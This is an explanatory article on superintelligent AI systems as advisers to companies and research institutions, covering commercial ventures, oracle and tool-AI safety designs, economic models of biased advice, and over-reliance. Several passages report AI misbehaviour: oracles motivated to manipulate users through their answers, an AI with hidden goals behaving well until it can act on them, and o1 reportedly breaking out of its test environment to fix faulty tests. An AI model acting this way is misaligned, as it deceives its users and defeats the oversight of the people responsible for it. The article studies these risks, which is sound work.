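# Superintelligent AI as an adviser to companies and research institutions: oversight, dependence and accountability

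## What is being proposed, and what exists already?

A superintelligent AI adviser would be an AI system far more capable than the best human experts. It would recommend decisions to a company or research institution, and people there would keep the right to accept or refuse them. No such system exists. Interest in the idea has grown because some AI developers expect to build systems within a few years that outperform the best executives and scientists, and because companies already give weaker systems some of the work that consultants, analysts and board advisers used to do. The idea is attractive because the client would get better analysis than any person could supply, while a person would still be accountable for the outcome. It is less clear whether that person would still be in charge.

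### Terms

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that designs proteins better than any biochemist is not superintelligent if it cannot also value a merger or spot a flaw in a clinical trial.

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends decisions to people who keep the right to accept or reject them. For example, a drug company might ask a system which of two compounds to take into human trials. The system is an adviser as long as the research director can choose the other compound. The client is the company or research institution that receives the advice, in this case the drug company. The supplier is the company that builds or runs the adviser, such as the developer of the underlying model or a software firm that built a product around the model.

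Human oversight means that people monitor, question, correct or stop an AI system and have the power to do so. A laboratory technician who can watch a system plan a chemical synthesis but cannot halt the run is not overseeing it. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that one had reason and means to reject, as when a finance director approves the adviser's sales forecast although her company's order book contradicts it. If she had no contrary evidence and no way to get any, approving the forecast would not be over-reliance, even if it proved wrong. The more an adviser's abilities exceed its client's, the fewer of its mistakes the client has the means to catch.

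In American documents from late 2026, "superintelligence" may simply mean AI. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the new term covers whatever US law already counts as AI. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans, such as a tool that forecasts demand for a product.

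ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" combines speed, recall, reasoning and judgement in unfamiliar situations into one property that can simply be increased. This is a fair objection where advice is concerned, because a system could out-calculate every analyst in a firm and still misjudge how the staff will take a reorganisation. A definition that requires superiority in "nearly all intellectual work" avoids the problem by stipulating that the system has judgement as well, but real systems may not acquire these abilities together.

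### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal seems to have no founding document. One has to assemble it from speeches, interviews and marketing, mostly by people who sell AI.

*Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, himself included, and that early versions might be only a couple of years away. The article leaves out the end of his sentence, "or doing better research than our best scientists", which appears in the Dailymotion transcript and extends the claim to research institutions. In the transcript, Altman also forecasts that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, but he grants that "of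 course we could be wrong". Altman heads a company that would sell such a system. He describes an AI doing the executive's job and does not mention one advising the executive.

Michael Ioffe comes closest to stating the whole proposal. He is chief executive of Arist, an American start-up whose AI agents (systems that take a series of steps toward a goal on their own) diagnose problems inside large companies. He told a Fortune forum in Detroit that he expects agents to recommend most big corporate changes within a few years, including layoffs and product launches, while executives keep the final say. Aaj Tak's Hindi-language account of his remarks, *'बॉस AI से पूछकर नौकरी से निकालेंगे', स्टार्टअप फाउंडर की डरावनी भविष्यवाणी*, describes how Arist's system chooses which employees to question, interviews them, picks follow-up questions based on their answers, and compares those answers with signals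 such as work records. The company claims to finish in 72 hours what takes a consultancy months. Ioffe also estimates that consultants misdiagnose the problem about 90% of the time, but no independent evidence supports that figure. Even on his account, executives would base their decisions on a picture of their firm put together by the system, which would also have chosen whom to ask.

Another argument for AI advisers is that they cost less. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026) claims in *Move 37 in the Boardroom* that any chief executive now has the equivalent of McKinsey on a laptop, and so does a plumber in a small town, whose trade never attracted top management talent. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a related promise that Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs made in May 2026. He said that a new services company his bank was founding with Anthropic,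 the developer of the Claude models, would "democratize access" to specialist engineers for firms that cannot now afford them. His remark supports the cost argument only indirectly, because he was talking about engineers rather than advice.

*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen 2026), written with Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum, argues that AI can help company directors, who work part-time and depend on what management chooses to show them, to analyse and question more of that material. On this view, an adviser could increase human control, at least a board's control over its executives. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but the argument can be assessed independently of that interest.

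The argument for such advisers is roughly that expert judgement is scarce, so large firms and rich institutes buy most of it and everyone else manages without. A trained model can serve one more client at little extra cost. If it is also better than any human expert, a regional hospital, or a university department with a single statistician, gets analysis that nobody can buy today. Under this proposal, the client's own people make the decisions, so they can contribute what the adviser lacks or has no standing to supply, such as a view of the institution's purpose, and they remain answerable for the result.

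The last step of the argument is the most important and has the least support. Altman's forecast is about capability and the plumber's laptop is about price. Neither bears on whether someone who cannot follow the adviser's reasoning is still deciding anything when she approves its conclusion. Ioffe asserts that executives will decide but doesn't explain how. Cheaper and better analysis also helps only clients that want to know the answer. Liberty notes that companies often hire McKinsey to provide cover for decisions they have already made, and that an AI will write a polished memo in favour of a terrible acquisition if someone asks it the right way.

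### Answering, recommending and acting

A manufacturer might connect an AI system to its purchasing records. When a buyer asks what the firm paid for steel last year, the system answers and leaves her to judge what to do. When she asks how to respond to rising prices, it recommends moving half the contract to another mill. The system is acting as an AI adviser only when it makes the recommendation. If it also has access to the ordering software, it can place the order itself, and the buyer can only complain afterwards unless the software holds each order for her approval.

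Commercial products seldom keep these jobs apart, partly because one model can do all of them and the difference between recommending an order and placing it may be only a permission setting. Suppliers also sell assistants and agents together. Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, is rolling out a Microsoft suite that combines the Copilot assistant with Agent 365, a product for AI agents. Other products start by answering questions or making suggestions and later carry out tasks. America.gov, the US government's new portal, now answers questions about public services, and MeriTalk reports that it should add passport renewals and Medicare enrolment later this year. CIOL's *OpenAI Acquires Travel Startup Odessia as Agentic AI Expands* (2026) describes the same shift in travel, from suggesting options to completing a booking, which requires live prices and payment systems.

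Pricing can also encourage suppliers to move from advice to action. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* concerns the services company that Anthropic launched with private-equity firms. A supplier paid by results earns nothing from a good recommendation that the client ignores, so it has some reason to prefer systems that act. This is an inference from the pricing, and nobody at Ode has said it. The line between answering and recommending is also blurred. A summary of board papers that opens with the risks of a deal is partly a recommendation against it, however the product is labelled. The definition of AI in US law does not draw these lines either. It lists predictions, recommendations and decisions together.

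Where the line falls therefore depends on how each client sets up the system. Lloyds' in-house platform for building agents, for example, is meant to keep "human oversight in key decisions" and lets teams monitor running agents, according to Scottish Financial News' *Lloyds rolls out Envoy to power responsible, scalable AI across the group*. How much oversight this provides depends largely on which decisions the bank counts as key.

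### What companies have bought so far

The largest recent ventures look at first like AI suppliers moving into management consulting. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). Its partners are 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that fit software into a client's existing systems), led by the private-equity firm TPG. The company agreed at launch to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 specialists. Buying a second firm, Northslope, takes the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

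A typical engagement begins with a diagnosis of where AI would create the most value. The client's leaders and OpenAI's engineers then pick a few workflows, and the engineers work inside the organisation to build, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and tools. Teams usually have one to five engineers and stay for months or years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by 赵 in a Chinese account, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. According to the same account, the company was still choosing its first clients some weeks after launch.

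Anthropic announced its own venture, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, a week before OpenAI. Lichtenberg, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, puts the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the intended clients are mid-sized organisations, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. In its example, engineers work with clinicians at a group of medical practices to find out what takes up their time, then build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' prior authorisations. The venture launched in July as Ode, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode, AI Services Company* (2026), and Hornstein's *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* reports that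 it bought a consultancy in August. Anthropic is also investing in a similar European company, which the investment firm Hg announced in November. Hg's *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026) says the company's engineers will help businesses build on Claude.

These companies mostly install AI systems. They do not sell strategic advice, and a client deciding whether to enter the Brazilian market would go elsewhere. According to Lichtenberg's headline, Anthropic is taking a shot at the consulting industry, which is right about consultants who implement technology but misleading about those who advise chief executives. Human engineers do give some advice at the start of a project, when they assess where AI would help most, and they work for firms whose purpose is to put the supplier's models to use.

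The ventures also complicate the claim that expert analysis will be cheap for everyone. Querying a model may cost little, but getting it to understand one particular bank evidently takes engineers months on site, since the ventures' backers have put up billions of dollars to supply them. A much stronger system might reduce this obstacle by reading the records and interviewing the staff itself, as Arist's agents already do, but the client would have to give it far more access.

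Consultancies are at once customers, investors and rivals of the AI suppliers. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey hold stakes in OpenAI's venture. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network, and Anthropic says they bring Claude expertise to their own practitioners. In October Anthropic put $100 million into an academy that is to train 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027, with Accenture, Capgemini, Deloitte, Bain and McKinsey among the first to take part, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic s’apprêterait à se lancer dans le conseil en IA en Europe*. The companies do not disclose in these announcements how much of a consultant's recommendation now comes from a model. A company that has never bought an AI adviser may still be getting AI advice under a consultant's name.

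The closest existing arrangement to the one proposed is the use of AI in boardrooms. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent, built by Board Intelligence, to support its board. ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI* describes a tool that sifts confidential papers, helps directors prepare for meetings, looks for bias in their decisions and is trained to give guidance on cybersecurity, sustainability, finance and mergers. The bank's corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, described its use of AI more modestly, telling Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions.

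Other organisations preceded Lloyds. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* lists two examples from 2024: Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer on the board of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company, and Alice Ing, a virtual adviser to the board of the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote, which makes it more than an adviser.

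*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports further examples from the head of Diligent, which sells board software. One chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. Clients also want AI specialists on the Middle East or on sustainability, in place of outside advisers. He names none of the companies, but the kind of advice is still interesting. An AI that argues against every deal gives the directors objections to answer and leaves the conclusion to them, which is much easier to oversee than a single confident recommendation.

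There is little survey data on boards' use of AI, and most of it comes from a company that sells the technology. In the most quoted figure, 49% of directors say their board is actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. Board Intelligence, which makes Lloyds' agent, got that figure from a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. It doesn't measure use, since a board can review the question without using AI. Jørgensen, also of Board Intelligence, repeats the figure and adds that nearly half of public companies have yet to enable AI formally in board work. Their directors may still be using it, since Birchall finds that boards often do so without a formal policy. The GC100, an association of general counsel and company secretaries in FTSE 100 companies, has less of a commercial interest. Its poll covered the use of AI to prepare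 board papers and minutes. Nail, in *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK Boardrooms*, counts this among the lower-risk uses and notes that there were only 109 respondents, some of whom skipped questions.

Existing practice is decent evidence of what clients ask for and how suppliers package it, and those habits may well persist when the systems improve. But no board has yet had an adviser much better than everyone else involved, so we can infer little from current practice about what would happen then.

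### How capable current systems are

Current systems are extremely strong in some kinds of reasoning and uneven in the work of an organisation. On November 21, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians are still checking the proof. Two years earlier, it was news that a model could solve the hardest problems in an American school competition. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concludes that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang has an interest in saying so, but even if he is right, those gaps cover much of what a company or laboratory needs from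 an adviser, which has to know the trade, reach the right records, and find out what happens when someone tries the idea. The Spanish bank BBVA, for example, had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer helped rebuild it, adding agents that check the output of other agents. According to 赵, accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. This large gain, reported by a bank that is also a founding partner in OpenAI's venture, still leaves the tool wrong about one time in five on a single, well-defined task. Nobody has shown that any present system can beat the best credit analysts and the best people in nearly every other department, as the proposed adviser would have to.

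## Does limiting an AI to advice keep people in charge?

Researchers proposed confining a powerful AI to answering questions, as a safety measure, long before companies could buy such a system. An AI that can only answer cannot move money or start a chemical synthesis, so a person has to act before any of its ideas takes effect, and that person can decline. How much control this gives the client depends mostly on what the client can find out without the AI.

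### The case for an AI that only answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They see no strong reason why AI should stop at human-level intelligence, and they worry that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. Getting the goals right had proved harder than people expected, so they considered restricting the system's actions instead. They criticise methods of controlling an oracle and conclude only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI.

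Holden Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful. His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another. A tool AI in his sense calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then shows people the result and the alternatives in a form they can use. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so he expected they could run even a very capable planner as a tool. Unlike an oracle, which might have goals of its own that its makers hope to contain, Karnofsky's tool has no goals and so no reason to trick anyone.

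In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how one might build an AI that only advises. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of actions open to a system. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they have in mind. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances. Its world model would generate causal explanations of the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine would take a question and a candidate answer and return the probability that the answer is right, averaged over all the explanations.

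Suppose a drug company asks whether a compound will damage the liver, and two explanations fit the laboratory results equally well. One implies a 90% chance of damage and the other 10%. Ordinary training can leave a model relying on only one explanation, so it might report 10% with great confidence. The Scientist AI should average the two and report 50%, so the company would know it needs another experiment. Each question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

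Real networks would only approximate this. Bengio and colleagues say that the methods they rely on have so far worked on small, specialised theories, and that to their knowledge nobody has tried them at the scale of the leading models. The Scientist AI is a research plan, and answering questions does not give today's commercial advisers its safety properties.

### How an answer can still do harm

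An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, still affects the world through the people who act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate users through their answers, and that a very intelligent one might be good at it. They propose two designs to remove the motive. In the counterfactual oracle, a mechanism occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. The developers score the system only on those occasions, by comparing the erased answer with what later happened, so it can't raise its score by influencing a reader. The low-bandwidth oracle can give only a little information, for instance by choosing from a short list of answers written by people.

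Both designs would suit some business questions. A retailer could get next quarter's sales forecast from a counterfactual oracle. It could not easily ask whether to buy a competitor, because nobody can follow advice they haven't read, so there may be no outcome to score the advice against. Having the AI choose from a short list works for a decision between two compounds, if the company is happy with the list it wrote. But the company gives up the options it had not thought of, which are much of what it would hope to get from a superintelligence.

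Even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts. If an adviser tells a bank that a borrower will probably fail, the bank may withdraw credit, causing the borrower to fail. If the adviser had predicted survival, the bank might have continued the loan, and that prediction would have come true too. A system trained only for accuracy could give either answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. The bank would then learn how the borrower would do if nobody had consulted the adviser, which is probably what a lender ought to know.

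They also concede that some of the dangers of agents could return if someone asks the Scientist AI for a plan of action, because searching for plans that achieve a goal resembles the training that produces goal-seeking systems. Suggesting such plans is the ordinary work of an AI adviser. It would be safer for a client to write out its own options and ask only for the probable consequences of each, but that is closer to forecasting than to advice. A client could also undo the protection unintentionally. If it repeatedly asks what to do next, does it and reports the result, it turns a question-answering system into an agent that acts through people.

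Bengio and colleagues would guard against this with a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm from each answer and withholds the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. The copy must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation.

A related weakness of Karnofsky's tool is that people choose from its summary. *Tools versus agents* imagines a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. That choice is easy, but the plans a company receives will not be described so clearly. A cost-cutting plan might appear as "consolidate suppliers in one region", with the added flood risk left out because nobody told the system to count it. The system can omit a serious drawback without intending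 to deceive, because it must know what the reader cares about to select which consequences to mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* therefore treats the tool as one more kind of oracle, a "planning Oracle".

*Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether an oracle considers the consequences of its answers and cares about them enough to warn the user. The question is awkward for anyone who wants an adviser without goals. A good human lawyer asked to draft a contract will mention that the deal looks illegal. A system with no preferences about outcomes has no such reason to speak up, so the client has to think to ask whether the deal is legal. The guard that Bengio and colleagues propose would partly address this, because it would assess every answer for harm without being asked. Its definition of harm would still have to cover the client's interests as well as catastrophes.

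These arguments concern superintelligence directly, so they do not depend on extrapolating from weaker systems, but they are not empirical evidence. They do show that an AI without the power to act still has influence over whoever has that power.

### Why tools may turn into agents

Even if a safe tool AI is possible, clients might not keep it as a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that users want results and regard advice as a poor substitute. A trader wants profit, for example, and even excellent advice on a share price is little help if it will be out of date in microseconds. Having a person approve each step also limits how fast the whole process can go. If human review takes half the time of every decision, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed, and a competitor that drops the review has no such limit.

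Gwern illustrates this with advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The precedent is useful because human judgement went from essential to harmful within about a decade while the rules stayed the same. Chess also has a clear result, so players could see when they had stopped helping. A company rarely learns whether its merger would have gone better without the board's changes, so it could keep useless reviewers for years or dismiss useful ones.

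The pressure to let an AI act without human approval should vary with the decision. A firm that reprices a million products a day cannot have a person approve each change, whereas a board loses little by spending an afternoon on an acquisition that will take a year to complete. Gwern grants that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move from advising to acting, though he expects the pressure to remain. So AIs will probably stay limited to advice longest for infrequent, expensive decisions, where clients also get the least feedback on whether the advice was good.

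Gwern also argues that agents will give better advice. An agent can do whatever a tool can by refraining from other actions, and it can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. If he is right, the best adviser on the market will be an agent whose owner has restricted it to giving recommendations. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that engineers cannot make a system docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests.

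Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text, which involves no action in the world, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a system could design good experiments from probabilities alone. If so, clients might get most of the benefit without an agent. But developers now train models heavily to carry out tasks, and no non-agentic system has matched those models. Bengio's group also thinks that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems, and that only coordination could stop this trend.

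An AI's advice can add to the pressure to give it control. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the client's resources effectively, and that the most effective of these may be the AI. If a manufacturer asks how to cut its steel costs, the honest answer may be to give the system control of the ordering software. Managers who rejected that advice to stay in control would have to justify the higher costs to shareholders.

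### Formal and real authority

Even if an AI only gives advice, its client may not be deciding much. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Someone who holds the right but lacks the relevant information will often approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior still holds the formal right to decide.

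In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, but cannot tell them apart without research. If her research succeeds, she chooses the project that suits her best. If it fails and her agent knows the options, she accepts the agent's proposal as long as their interests are close enough that, on average, it will be better for her than doing nothing. She does not pick another project at random because it could be one of the disastrous ones.

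Suppose a board has an AI adviser that always knows the options. The best project for the board is worth 1, any other is worth 0, and the adviser prefers the board's best project in 80% of cases. If the board's own staff can work out the best project 60% of the time, and the board follows the adviser when they can't, it can expect 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.92. Handing the choice to the adviser would yield 0.80, so the right to decide is worth 0.12. If the analysis becomes so difficult that the staff succeed only 5% of the time, the board can expect 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.81, and its right to decide is worth 0.01. If the staff never succeed, that right is worth nothing, because the board still votes but the outcome is the same as if the adviser had chosen.

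The numbers are invented, but the effect would be in the same direction with any numbers of this kind. The board loses real authority when it becomes less able to find things out for itself, either because the problems become harder or because it stops paying staff to investigate. A stronger adviser does not by itself reduce that authority.

Aghion and Tirole's argument for delegation applies less well to AI advisers. In their model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss may gain by giving up control. An AI adviser has no obvious need for such encouragement. A company can check the adviser's work as often as it likes without discouraging it, which removes one of the usual reasons for trusting experts and leaving them alone.

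The model also leaves out some of the board's power. Directors decide what to ask and what the company is for, and they can replace the adviser. They may also be able to check an analysis they could not have produced, as a mathematician can verify a proof she would never have found. These powers give the board some real authority, but only to the extent that it uses them. A board that approves every recommendation because the last fifty turned out well has kept only formal authority. Experiments with current systems suggest that people do accept advice they had reason to doubt.

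### What biased advice costs

Aghion and Tirole's agent either knows the options or does not. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), examine what a well-informed adviser will reveal when it wants something slightly different from what the client wants. "Wants" here means only that the adviser chooses its messages to bring about a particular result, and it need not have feelings to do so.

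A drug company, for example, might have to set the budget for a research programme. The right budget is between zero and $100 million, and before taking advice the company considers every figure equally likely. In units of $100 million, the state (the right budget) is uniform on 0 to 1. The adviser knows the right budget but wants the company to spend $10 million more, perhaps because the adviser's supplier sells the computing power the programme would use. The adviser's bias is therefore 0.1. Losses are quadratic, so the company's loss is the square of its error. A budget that is off by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and one that is off by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04.

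Suppose the right budget is $50 million, but the adviser wants the company to spend $60 million, so the adviser would recommend $60 million. The company knows about the bias and would subtract $10 million. The adviser would expect this and recommend $70 million, and so on. The company therefore cannot believe any precise figure the adviser gives.

Vague messages can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right budget is "low" (from 0 to 0.3) or "high" (from 0.3 to 1), and the company chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right budget is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the messages. For any other budget, the true message gets the adviser closer to what it wants, so it has no reason to lie.

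A third message would not work, because the adviser stays honest only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no length, the three would need a total of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. So even an adviser that knows the exact answer can credibly say only whether the budget should be low or high.

When the company chooses the middle of a range, its expected loss, measured as squared error, is the range's length squared divided by 12. The low range has length 0.3 and comes up 30% of the time, and the high range has length 0.7 and comes up 70% of the time, so the overall expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031. Without advice, the company would choose 0.5, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If it let the adviser set the budget, the budget would always be 0.1 too high and the loss would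 be 0.01, about a third of the expected loss when the company takes advice but keeps the decision.

Wouter Dessein shows in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a client does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with the client's uncertainty. In the budget example, delegation is better for any known bias below about 0.29. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the client worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because the adviser shapes its proposals to get them past the veto. Under the proposal discussed here, people keep the right to say no, but a company that cared only about results and knew its adviser's bias would often have good reason to give up that right.

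This reasoning would be stronger if a superintelligent adviser took on questions the client knew even less about. Suppose that the right budget could lie anywhere from zero to $200 million while the bias stayed at $10 million. The adviser could then send three credible messages. The company's expected loss would be about 0.064 if it took advice and kept the decision, more than six times the loss from delegating, which would still be 0.01.

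All of this assumes an adviser that anticipates the client's reaction and chooses its words for their effect, which is what causes the losses in Crawford and Sobel's model. A tool of Karnofsky's kind would be much easier to handle, even if it were biased. If a program added $10 million to every figure regardless of how people used it, a company that knew this could subtract $10 million and lose nothing. Whether an AI is a tool or an agent therefore affects how much its bias harms the company.

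### When the client does not know the bias

Companies can often guess a human adviser's interests. For example, an investment banker who earns a fee only if a deal closes probably favours the deal. But an AI adviser's bias could come from its supplier's commercial interests, flaws in its training or goals that nobody intended. Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *AI as IA* that a company selling such an adviser could program it to nudge users toward choices that benefit the company or its business partners, and that developers could also introduce biases by accident. They suggest certification and detailed reasons for each recommendation. Both should help with a crude bias, but a capable adviser could still give convincing reasons for a budget that was $10 million too high.

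Suppose the drug company believes the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. If it follows Dessein's result and delegates, every budget is 0.3 too high. The loss is 0.09, which is nine times what the company expected and worse than taking no advice. If the company keeps the decision, it still chooses 0.15 when the adviser says "low" and 0.65 when the adviser says "high", but the adviser now says "high" whenever the right budget is above 0.1. The expected loss rises to about 0.071. The table adds an arrangement in which the adviser sets the budget but cannot go above $90 million.

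| Arrangement | Loss if the bias is 0.1, as believed | Loss if the bias is really 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Take advice, then decide | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| Let the adviser decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Let the adviser decide, up to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.063 |

Full delegation goes from second best to worst. The ceiling does well in both columns because it stops the most excessive budgets, whatever causes them. It works only if the company knows in which direction the adviser is biased. If the adviser recommended budgets 0.3 too low, a ceiling of 0.9 would achieve nothing.

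Delegation also causes a loss when the adviser's bias averages out to zero. If the adviser is equally likely to aim 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, the loss is still 0.09, because it is the square of the error and errors in opposite directions do not cancel. A client would therefore learn very little about whether to delegate from a supplier's assurance that its system has no bias on average.

A client that makes many similar decisions can discover the bias. In the example, the adviser would say "high" about 90% of the time instead of the 70% the company expected, so a few dozen budgets might raise suspicion. A company that makes one large acquisition in ten years has too few decisions to detect the bias this way. Good behaviour on small decisions may not show that the adviser can be trusted on large ones either, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI with goals of its own could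 rationally behave well until it had the means to achieve them. Researchers can test models for concealed steering, but Dessein's argument would give a rational client grounds to hand over decisions only if those tests established an upper limit on the bias.

### The adviser's character, and who can consult it

If clients can neither repeat the analysis nor measure the bias, they depend heavily on how the developer made the adviser behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect superintelligent advisers could differ greatly in character. An adviser might willingly tell a politician how to advance his narrow interests, or it might help only with aims that benefit society. It might be sycophantic and confirm what its user already believed, or disagree and press the user to reconsider. They think early work on model specifications, the documents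 in which developers set out how a model should behave, could establish norms that carry over to much stronger systems.

The same differences would matter inside a company. Suppose a chief executive asks an AI adviser how to get a doubtful acquisition past his directors. A compliant adviser drafts the most persuasive board paper it can. One with different instructions might help with the paper but insist on including the strongest case against the deal. The directors learn far more from the second paper, though the executive's formal authority is the same in both cases. Someone at the supplier decided how the adviser would respond when writing its specification, probably without this company in mind.

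MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models. That is plausible for clients that want the right answer, but less so for the companies that, as Liberty noted, hire consultants to provide cover for decisions they have already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse also observe that government officials select advisers largely for loyalty and ideological conformity, and that decision-makers might follow superintelligent advice only when it appeals to their intuition. Such people would remain in charge but would gain little from a better adviser.

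They think early decisions could also change who has access to superintelligent advice. It might reach only the leaders of AI companies, or influential groups in one country, or it might be open to almost everyone. They warn that if only a few people have it, everyone else may find it hard to hold those few accountable. Aghion and Tirole's distinction suggests why this could also happen within a single client. When the chief executive can consult the adviser and the directors cannot, he can test his plans against analysis they cannot match, and real authority moves from the board to him. Directors with their own access could ask the adviser the same questions and compare its answers with what he told them. They might still not understand the analysis, but he could no longer choose which parts of it they saw.

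## Do decision-makers follow AI advice too readily?

In experiments, people often accept wrong AI advice, even when they could have done better alone. They also reject right advice, and this mistake causes a larger share of the harm as advisers improve, because there is more right advice to reject. Telling people to be more sceptical therefore doesn't solve the problem. A client needs people who reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, and the more accurate the adviser, the better they must be at telling the two apart.

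### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Suppose an adviser recommends that a retailer close one of its shops. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the retailer may accept or reject it, which gives four possible results.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance, if the person had reason and means to reject it | Appropriate rejection |

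Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance more broadly, as any reliance on a language model beyond its capabilities. One of their examples also meets the narrower definition in the table. Lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented, and any of the lawyers could have looked the cases up.

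Ibrahim and colleagues also treat over-reliance as a behaviour, regardless of how people feel about the AI. A manager may distrust the adviser and still approve its recommendation because she has eleven more to review. Surveys of how much staff trust AI are therefore a poor measure of over-reliance. The share of recommendations that staff accept is also a poor measure, because if an adviser is right 95% of the time, someone who approves everything without reading it will show appropriate reliance in 95% of cases.

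### Automation bias and anchoring

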